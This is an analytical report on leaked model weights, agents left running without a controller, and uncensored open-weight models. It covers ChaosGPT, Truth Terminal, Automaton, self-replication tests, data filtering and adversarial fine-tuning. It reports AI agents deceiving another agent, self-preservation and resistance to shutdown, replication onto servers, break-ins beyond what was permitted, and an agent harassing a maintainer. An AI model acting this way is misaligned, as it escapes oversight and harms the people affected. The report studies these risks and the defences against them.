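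Mensch's phrase is the only published account of the employee's motive, and it comes from a company with an interest in making the leak sound harmless. Other people explained why they welcomed the leak. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user admitted that sharing a leaked model was "kinda not playing by the rules", but praised open access to knowledge and the thrill of having something the developer never meant people to have. The user also argued that trying to withdraw a model people had already seen was pointless. Presser had given much the same mixture of reasons.

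### Why nobody could get the weights back

Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in. Mistral's customer already had the model, and whoever leaked LLaMA seems to have used a link that Meta had issued. Strong defences against outside hackers would not have stopped either person, because each copy was already outside its developer's control. A developer also has to trust each additional recipient not to leak the model.

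A watermark or a personal download link can help identify a leaker afterwards, and knowing this may deter some people. It evidently didn't deter these two, though the LLaMA leaker may not even have noticed the link among the files.

Once the files were public, Meta could act only against copies it could find on hosts that would cooperate. It switched off its own download link, but Presser's replacement was up within hours. It could send notices to companies such as GitHub and Hugging Face, but a torrent has no central host that can remove the files, and people can keep sharing them as long as a few computers hold a complete set between them. All four versions of LLaMA came to about 235 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

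Because LLaMA ran on users' own machines, Meta also couldn't close anyone's account or fix faults in copies already in circulation. It could publish a better version, but users could keep the old one or their altered copies.

The law can still deter companies from using leaked weights in products they sell to the public. Presser himself warned that Meta's lawyers might pursue anyone who charged for access to LLaMA. Private users, and criminals in countries with weak enforcement, face much less legal risk.

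### How much harm the leak did

In March 2023, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", while Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one.

The known harm was small. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that there did not seem to be any documented cases of malicious use of language models. Their remark is weak evidence about LLaMA, since it dates from the first days after the leak and excludes cheating by students and websites full of AI-written spam. The senators' letter is better evidence, because they wrote it three months later and had good reason to cite the worst cases they could find. Their examples of what people had done with LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the incorrect and troubling answers that Alpaca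 gave before Stanford withdrew it.

They also pointed out that LLaMA would write a note in which a supposed son asks for money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT would refuse. Most swindlers could write such a note themselves, though a model might help them produce thousands, each tailored to its recipient. The letter gave no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA this way.

Some misuse probably went undetected, because Meta couldn't see what people did with LLaMA on their own computers and a scam message doesn't show which model wrote it. A modest increase in spam could easily have gone unnoticed, though a disaster would have been much harder to miss.

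Alternatives to LLaMA also limited its marginal risk. Its largest version was roughly comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI already offered to paying customers, although with controls that LLaMA lacked. Meta had described LLaMA's training data in a paper, and by April 2023 the company Together was building an open reproduction of the dataset. In July anyone could download Llama 2. The leak therefore gave people access to such a model perhaps a few months earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

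Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, raised a different concern, telling The Verge that companies would become less willing to share technology if people abused good-faith attempts to share it. Meta became more open afterwards, though other companies may not have.

This is fairly good evidence that releasing a model like LLaMA in 2023 was not a catastrophe. But LLaMA did little harm largely because it could do little, so its leak is poor evidence about leaks of much more capable models. It could take in only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, or about 1,500 English words. Meta used about 70 times as much computation to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released openly in July 2024, as it had for LLaMA. One of its Llama 4 models, from April 2025, could take in 10 million tokens. Today's leading open-weight models can also write software and work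 as agents, which the 2023 weights could not do reliably.

The leaked LLaMA weights are therefore obsolete, and someone looking for a model to misuse would do better to download a current one legally. But a leak of one of today's best closed models could give people access to abilities that no open-weight model yet has. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models, which is another reason not to extrapolate from LLaMA.

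Presser pointed out that people had also called GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, too dangerous to release, and that four years later nobody cared about it. This is a fair reason to be sceptical of confident predictions of disaster. But GPT-2 and LLaMA were both weak by current standards, and Presser himself thought that letting anyone experiment with such systems might become dangerous within ten years.

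His argument depends on people being able to tell when that point has come. Clark doubted that they could, because developers don't fully know what a model can do when they release it. Someone may discover a dangerous ability only after the weights have spread, when it is too late to take them back.

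## ChaosGPT and other agents set running without a controller

In early April 2023, about a month after the LLaMA leak, an anonymous YouTuber gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity and left it running. The agent, ChaosGPT, searched the web, posted on Twitter and did no known harm. Other people have since built agents to act with less human control, or none, usually as art, research or business. Most of these agents still depended on a machine, an account or a model that somebody could switch off.

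### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that turned a language model into an agent. On its own, a language model only produces text. Auto-GPT gave the model a goal and prompted it for a plan and a first step. If the step was a web search, the program ran the search and fed the results back to the model, which then generated another step. This repeated until the model's output marked the task as finished or someone stopped the program. Auto-GPT could also run code, save notes to files as a kind of memory, and start other agents to help.

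According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT's goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Its maker turned on "continuous mode", which let the agent run without a set end. Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) reports that the mode came with a warning that it was "potentially dangerous".

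ChaosGPT began by searching for the most destructive weapons available. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers who liked such weapons. It also started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to help with research. The second agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive the second agent and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching the web. By the time Vice wrote about the experiment, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

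Hendrycks and colleagues say ChaosGPT was harmless because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The video shows the first weakness, since the agent could read about a bomb but had no workable idea of how to get from there to its goal. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official paid service, so OpenAI could have closed the account at any time.

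Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the project bypassed the model's safety filters. If The Decoder is right that the model was GPT-3.5, the bypass was only partial, because GPT-3.5 played the villain in one role but refused to help the villain in the other.

### Mischief, warning or malice

Nobody knows who made ChaosGPT, so the best evidence of the maker's motive is what they did. They filmed the agent at work, put the video on YouTube and promoted the channel from the agent's Twitter account. From 9 April, the account tried to recruit internet personalities to its cause, according to Know Your Meme. Someone who seriously wanted to kill people would have had good reason to avoid this attention.

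The most likely explanation is a mix of mischief and curiosity. Inquirer suggests that the maker was curious whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity. The publicity could also have been meant as a warning about what later agents might do, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues treat the episode, but asking online celebrities to help destroy humanity looks more like a joke. A member of Auto-GPT's online community commented "This is not funny" when sharing the video.

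The agent was harmless only because it was incompetent. A capable agent with the same instructions would be dangerous even if its maker meant them as a joke.

### Truth Terminal and the bitcoin grant

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, became famous in 2024 as an AI with its own money. The researcher Andy Ayrey made it by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on his conversations with a version of Claude Opus he had jailbroken. The chatbot made crude jokes and promoted a mock religion from earlier conversations between chatbots.

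Ayrey was exploring how language models behave without their usual constraints. He said in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that people underestimate these models because they are used to seeing them play a helpful assistant. The philosopher Seth Lazar reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) that Ayrey saw the project as "a shot across the bow" from a future in which agents take part in the human economy.

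Ayrey gave up less control than the publicity suggested. The model wrote the posts, but he chose among its outputs, decided which messages it would answer and filtered out racism. He told International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* that he also checked for "infohazards", information that might harm its readers. Lazar points out that attempts to trick the bot into sending money were futile, because it could act only through Ayrey.

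On 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that Truth Terminal had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Brainworms USA reports that he found the project "hilarious" and called the money a one-time grant. In October an anonymous developer created GOAT, a cryptocurrency token based on the mock religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and people sent the bot tokens. When the price reached 52 cents, the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth about a million dollars. By 25 October the total market value of GOAT had reached almost $900 million.

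*Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) calls the bot of the same name "an autonomous chatbot". This is too strong, and Ayrey himself said it was only partly autonomous. But the token GOAT was worth more when people believed the bot acted alone. Lazar recounts that the token's price plummeted when someone wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that a human was writing the posts. Everyone who held GOAT therefore had a reason to play up the bot's independence, including Ayrey, whose tokens were worth more than $800,000 at the time.

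Concern for the AI seems to have been a minor motive at most. Ayrey said the model had told him that it did not want to be deleted and that it felt sad when he turned it off. He found its messages disturbing, but warned that people who think such systems have souls are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". He planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet. According to Brainworms USA, he was still holding the donations on its behalf in 2025.

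### An agent with its own password

Outsiders could not check whether Ayrey was writing Truth Terminal's posts himself. In October 2024, members of the AI developer Nous Research and the blockchain groups Teleport and Flashbots tried to solve this problem with an agent called TEE_HEE. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes it as a social experiment in proving that no human was secretly in charge.

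The agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. It alone held the password to its X account and the key to its cryptocurrency wallet. The hardware issued a signed certificate showing which program was running, so outsiders could check whether it matched the published code. For the first week, the makers could not post as TEE_HEE, delete its posts or spend its money.

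TEE_HEE's developers kept two ways to intervene. The agent ran on a single machine, which they could unplug at any time, and after seven days the system would give them the account password. They also relied on an outside company, OpenRouter, to run the language model that wrote the posts. The proof was therefore incomplete, because the seal protected the agent's account and memory, but people still had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

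TEE_HEE's makers set it to post every half hour. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates its "birth" to 3:16 p.m. on 29 October, and by 4:45 a stranger had created a token in its name. TEE_HEE's makers said they had nothing to do with any token, so they don't seem to have wanted a quick profit.

Their announcement uses the language of AI rights, calling AIs "genuine subjects" with a right to refuse requests. But it also calls the agent a pet rock, so it is hard to tell how much of this they meant. The seven-day limit is better evidence of what they believed, because people who thought they were freeing a person would be unlikely to arrange to get its password back a week later.

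Another project from 2024, Spore.fun, went further by letting agents reproduce. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that hold their own wallets, launch tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Some lines survived and others died out. The descendants also came to differ in ideology, apparently only from exposure to social media. This suggests that a maker who walks away can't count on the agent staying the same.

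### Agents that have to earn their keep

By early 2026, AI agents had their own discussion forum, Moltbook. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, first compared it to science fiction and later called it a "dumpster fire", according to Fortune (2026). The agents there generally worked on someone's behalf, but Sigil Wen, a Canadian engineer, claimed to have built one that didn't need to work for anyone.

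In February 2026 Wen announced the Automaton, which he called the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. Writing as Sigil in the project's public notes, he argued that people had built minds that could think for themselves but had not let them act for themselves. An automaton has a wallet and pays for its own servers. If it runs out of money, it stops. Bankless points out that none of the parts was new and that Wen's contribution was to combine them around this rule.

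According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen also argued that building autonomous AI openly is safer than building it behind closed doors. Openness lets outsiders examine the code, but they could do that just as well without anyone running large numbers of unsupervised agents.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Wen on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." According to ForkLog, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He argued that an agent that people rarely correct produces low-quality material instead of solving people's problems.

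Wen gave up approving each purchase but kept a great deal of control. Anyone can download and change the agent's code, but an unsigned commentary on the site of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, notes that Wen's Conway project controls the closed services that the agents run on. Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for them. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investor newsletter, reports that the agents use existing models such as Claude and GPT. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls this kind of arrangement automation rather than autonomy.

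The available results are not impressive. TBPN Digest repeats a claim that thousands of agents were running and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, but nobody seems to have checked the number, and fast spending is not evidence of earnings. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, presents what purport to be an agent's own financial records. The agent spent about $30 a day and earned roughly two cents for every dollar spent. Websites suspended its accounts, and one marketplace rejected all its bids for work. These figures are also unverified, though people have less reason to invent a failure than a success.

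Agents have had more success at buying things. In February 2026 one reportedly rented a server, set up a second agent there and used its own wallet to pay for the second agent's access to a model. The company that sold the access called this its first documented sale to an agent acting autonomously, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026).

In November 2026 a developer who calls himself Vechen reported an experiment in which he told several leading models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By his account, one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and the date when its subscription would expire. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, created about 40 helper agents and won around $5 in online competitions in 30 hours. Vechen had connected the model to his own software, which he had designed to let agents schedule and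 rewrite themselves, and his message strongly hinted that the model should act on its own. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* nevertheless presents this as an AI acting for its own survival without any order to do so.

It is also unclear how the experiment ended. Vechen wrote that he had cut off the agent's internet, its cloud account and the site where it earned money, "and none of it worked". OhmyNews took this to mean the agent had stopped, but it could equally mean that his attempts to stop it failed.

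### What an agent needs to keep running

To outlast its maker's involvement, an agent needs computing power, money, credentials and a model.

Computing power is the most basic of these, and the agent has to pay for it. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. If the agent could have used that model, it would have had about $32 left for everything else. A maker could also pay in advance to run an agent that isn't profitable. At samiopenlife's rate of $30 a day, a year would cost about $11,000.

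Running out of money may not stop an agent permanently either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that an agent running on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty, and that anyone can revive it decades later by adding funds.

Credentials are harder for an agent to get than for a person. A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a key, but banks, hosting companies and many websites ask customers to identify themselves. An agent that uses accounts in its maker's name is not really independent of its maker.

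A closed model may be the hardest thing to replace. ChaosGPT could not have continued without GPT-3.5 or a substitute, however much money it had.

The people who could have stopped each agent therefore included many besides its maker.

| Agent | What the maker or operator could do | Who else could stop or restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Close the program | OpenAI, by cancelling access to the model; Twitter, by suspending the account |
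| Truth Terminal | Stop posting for it, withhold its money or switch it off | X, by suspending the account. Meta could not recall the Llama weights |
| TEE_HEE | Unplug the machine; take back the account after seven days | OpenRouter, by refusing to run the model; X, by suspending the account |
| Automaton agents | Conway could stop supplying servers and payment services | Developers of closed models, by cancelling access; issuers of some digital currencies, by freezing funds |

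These controls work only if somebody uses them. Qu and colleagues describe a setup in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet and sends its maker a share of any surplus. The maker could not stop the copies by withdrawing their money and, because they would be profitable, would have little reason to want anyone else to stop them.

An agent could also lose its controller by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* imagines a family that has a death certificate and a court order but cannot stop a dead man's agent from trading. It proposes a fictional rule, set in 2035, that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. It then shows how a capable agent might evade the rule by hiring people to help it pass identity checks and naming a fake human as its heir.

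### How far ChaosGPT's failure still reassures

Agents have made progress on all three abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues found missing in 2023. On long-term planning, Qu and colleagues cite agents from Anthropic that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, with little human guidance. They note that small early mistakes can still build up and ruin a long task.

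Agents can also break into computers, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In May 2026 the research group Palisade published a test in which AI models broke into vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves, according to Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*. A copy could then repeat the process on another target. The test took place in a test environment, so it doesn't show that such systems are spreading on the internet.

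Surviving and spreading remains the weakest of the three. In earlier tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could start up rented servers but had trouble passing identity checks and installing themselves reliably. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* summarises newer results that Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It worked, but so slowly that a 300-word answer would have taken more than 15 minutes.

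In a separate test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread AI software through a network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had made the devices easy to enter, and GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model rather than copying itself. So the experiments don't show that a model can spread by itself across ordinary household devices, although Anthropic's researchers estimated that smaller models might be able to by the end of 2026.

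Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* distinguishes a rogue agent, which acts against its operators' wishes, from a sovereign one, which nobody can shut down. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 were rogue but not sovereign. They did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, and OpenAI could have shut down the machines they were using. *On the Loose* suggests that the best current systems may already have the abilities needed to become sovereign. That is possible, but the evidence so far comes from separate tests of individual abilities. No one has publicly shown an agent that supports itself and evades shutdown for months.

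An agent that can't earn money honestly could also keep running by taking over other people's computers, since, as Playtech points out, it wouldn't have to pay for them. An agent with ChaosGPT's goals would have no reason to prefer paying for computers over taking them.

An agent can also do smaller harm long before it can survive alone. In February 2026 a volunteer maintainer of a free software project rejected an agent's contribution because the project accepted only human work. The agent publicly accused him of prejudice, and he responded with a post titled "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", The Innermost Loop reports.

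ChaosGPT's failure is therefore good evidence of the limits of GPT-3.5 but not of current agents. An agent running on a leading closed model today might be competent enough to do damage, so someone who repeated the joke would be relying on the developer to refuse the request or cut off the account. If they used an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the developer could do neither.

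## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Hobbyists and companies have published thousands of uncensored models, altered so that they rarely or never refuse. Their makers include people who believe in user control, people who run conversion services, and businesses that want a product to sell. Eric Hartford, one of the best-known makers, explained his reasons in a 2023 essay.

### Hartford's arguments

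Hartford is a former Microsoft software engineer who has released uncensored models based on Meta's Llama, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. He wrote the essay *Uncensored Models* because many people were asking how he made these models. He argued that people should control the software on their own computers, that one culture's values should not govern every model, and that refusals get in the way of legitimate research and fiction.

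The argument from ownership is persuasive for private use. Someone who asks a model on their own laptop for a violent story harms nobody, and the developer has little claim to supervise them. But Hartford also published his altered models, so strangers could use them for purposes he would never hear about. A right to alter one's own copy doesn't settle whether one may distribute it. The developer's licence may also forbid some uses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 98 uncensored models behind commercial websites and found that 25 had licences that did not allow commercial use.

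In his argument about culture, Hartford noted that developers had taught many of the open models of the time to hold a conversation by training them on ChatGPT's answers. He thought the models had picked up ChatGPT's values as well, which he described as American, with a liberal and progressive bias. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it another culture, because its outlook also comes from the text it was trained on. It is reasonable to worry about a few companies setting the limits of discussion for everyone, but someone who wants a model with different politics could train it towards them and keep its refusal to help make nerve gas.

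The same argument works better against state censorship. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors. That year Perplexity, an American AI search company, published an altered copy that would discuss them. Its aim was much narrower than removing every refusal. Perplexity also had a business reason, since it appears to have built a research product on R1, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The altered copy had the second-highest number of "likes" among the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored.

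Most people who alter Chinese models don't seem to be protesting against Beijing. The share of new uncensored releases based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs attributes the rise to the availability of Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's popular Qwen models.

Hartford's argument about research and fiction is the best supported. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Opus. Their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. CBS News does not say whether those models had had their refusals removed. The episode shows that safeguards can block legitimate work, but not that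 researchers need a model without any safeguards.

A model that will write a murder scene but refuse to supply a working recipe for poison would suit most writers. But trained refusals are imprecise, and a novelist may find it easier to download an uncensored model than to get a cautious one to write the scene. Developers could give vetted researchers a less restricted version, but this would not help amateurs or people without an institution behind them.

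Hartford seems to have been sincere. He asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, saying that both sides had some validity but his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct". He also received a grant of undisclosed size from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder later sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal. The grant was meant to let him work without needing to make a profit. A company that sells access to AI models later commissioned an uncensored model from him, which reportedly refuses only 2.2 per cent of requests.

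### Hobbyists, repackagers and sellers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face that had made an uncensored model. Of these, 61 per cent had published only one, which looks more like experimenting than campaigning. But 22 accounts had made 31 per cent of the uncensored models.

A largely separate group of at least 1,011 accounts repackages these models as smaller files that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. One belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only about 6 per cent are uncensored, so he probably has no cause to promote. Another takes requests from the public. The third seems to have chosen models because their descriptions advertised them as uncensored.

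The repackagers make uncensored models much harder to withdraw. On average each original has 2.4 repackaged copies, usually under someone else's account, and these stay online if Hugging Face deletes the original. One of the three large accounts has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still circulating.

Uncensored models have also become easier to make. Makers released about 89 original ones a month in the 22 months before November 2025. Then someone published a program that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of applications using uncensored models had begun to climb earlier, in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install. Convenience seems to have mattered more to people building applications than the number of models available.

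### Three attempts to count them

Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024, too many for anyone to test them all. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 likely candidates and traced which models and datasets each had come from. They trained a classifier on examples labelled by people to infer which of the rest were uncensored. 10a Labs searched for telltale words in several languages and had GPT-5 sort the results. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) drew on 8,608 repositories and tested 20 representative models.

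| Study | Period | What it counted | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 models, including compressed copies | 69 per cent, from a sample of 84 models |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published October 2025 | 8,608 repositories of modified models | 74 per cent, from 20 models |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not tested |

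These totals don't show a trend, because each study used its own definition. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that had never learned to refuse. About three-quarters of their models were compressed copies of others. 10a Labs tried to count only deliberate alterations, but relied on GPT-5's sorting, which no person checked. Growth within a single study is better evidence of a trend. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

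Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all. But ten models account for almost half of these, and only about 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million, is the original version of Mistral 7B, which its developer released without refusal training. Downloads may also outnumber users, because one user or automated system can download the same file many times.

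Uncensored models still refuse some harmful requests. Lin and colleagues put 55 such requests to each model in their sample. The uncensored models answered about 70 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for ordinary models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 89 per cent of requests for malware but only 53 per cent of those involving hate, insults or violence. The study counted any response that contained none of 227 common refusal phrases as an answer, so some of the answers may have been useless. But when two other AI models rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, the uncensored models averaged above 4 and the ordinary ones below 2.

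### Refusing an answer and not knowing it

People can cheaply remove refusal training from published weights. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights.

Researchers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from models after pretraining, which they call unlearning, but further training usually brings it back. Developers can instead filter dangerous documents out of the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. If someone later removes the model's refusals, it will respond to dangerous questions but lack the information needed to answer them.

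O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

Their filter could work in two stages. A simple program looked for terms associated with dangerous biology and passed the roughly 92 per cent of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, including some harmless ones, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training data.

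The researchers tested the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their general abilities did not suffer noticeably.

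O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. That was more than ten times as many steps as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid those later defences, but it did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

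In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. The attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and material that would really help someone build a weapon might be even harder to assemble.

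Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question. An agent with a search engine could find such text, although the researchers point out that its user could too. Another defence made models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood attackers who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

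Filtering also doesn't seem to work well against general tendencies such as abusiveness, because a model can insult people without the precise facts it would need to explain how to grow a pathogen. This limits what filtering can do about uncensored models in practice, since many are made for sexual role-play, which doesn't require any knowledge of virology.

#### Results since *Deep Ignorance*

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. One likely reason is that the remaining half covered many of the same facts. This comparison is less reliable than the one in *Deep Ignorance* because the two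 OpenAI models differed in other ways.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering is most durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for niche scientific topics, and computer security is difficult because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a similar problem with any information that has both good and bad uses, but still favours filtering as long as defences added later remain weak. It proposes that developers of closed models give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. This would address part of Hartford's complaint about research.

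Filtering has also worked in specialised biological models, which developers usually release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, without harming their performance on other tasks. The models had between 35 million and 3 billion parameters, and the effect was greater in the larger ones. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use in the most advanced models.

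In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered a subject out of the pretraining data and also actively suppressed it during pretraining. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical text, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much further training data as after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but the model is very small by current standards.

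As Tse and colleagues write, a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but a user with enough data can still teach it to the model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the work require more resources than most people have.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can find out what an unlocked version of its model could do by making one before release. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which does little to predict what an altered copy will do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could.

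They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with the help of a web browser, and the other in breaking into computer systems.

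The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model beat the human experts' score on one set of written questions but did worse than them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

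The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking barely improved. It could solve some self-contained puzzles, but no version completed any of the simulated network break-ins without hints. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which extra training in hacking did not fix.

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had already judged o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that level. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already matched or came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It released gpt-oss but not the altered versions.

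This was a much better test than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it. But OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its performance.

They also point out that if each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release may look acceptable when judged by marginal risk, even though the series as a whole can reach a dangerous level. The result for gpt-oss is also a poor guide to later models. In 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3, which Moonshot says outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks.

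### What people have done with uncensored models

Some tests of what models can produce have had alarming results. CBS News reports that Kimi 2.6 gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons after Mindgard jailbroke it. In late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, hosted a demonstration of uncensored models for members of the US House of Representatives. One member, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction", and described it as available on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026) points out that the models are on Hugging Face and GitHub, not on a black market. Nobody made a weapon in either demonstration or showed that the instructions would work.

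The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from Casper and colleagues, who report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Studies of whether chatbots refuse or comply don't measure this problem because it involves image generators.

Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on uncensored language models. Thirty-seven offered role-play with sexual or other adult content, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and some of its characters involved child sexual abuse. Its operator prohibited this material and began removing it, but some users evaded the rules. Subscriptions started at $19.99 a month, so the people running such sites may be motivated only by money.

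There is less evidence of other crimes. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models, mostly advertisements for applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a free model instead of paying for a commercial criminal chatbot. The listings show that some criminals want uncensored models, but an advertisement isn't evidence that the product helped anyone commit a crime.

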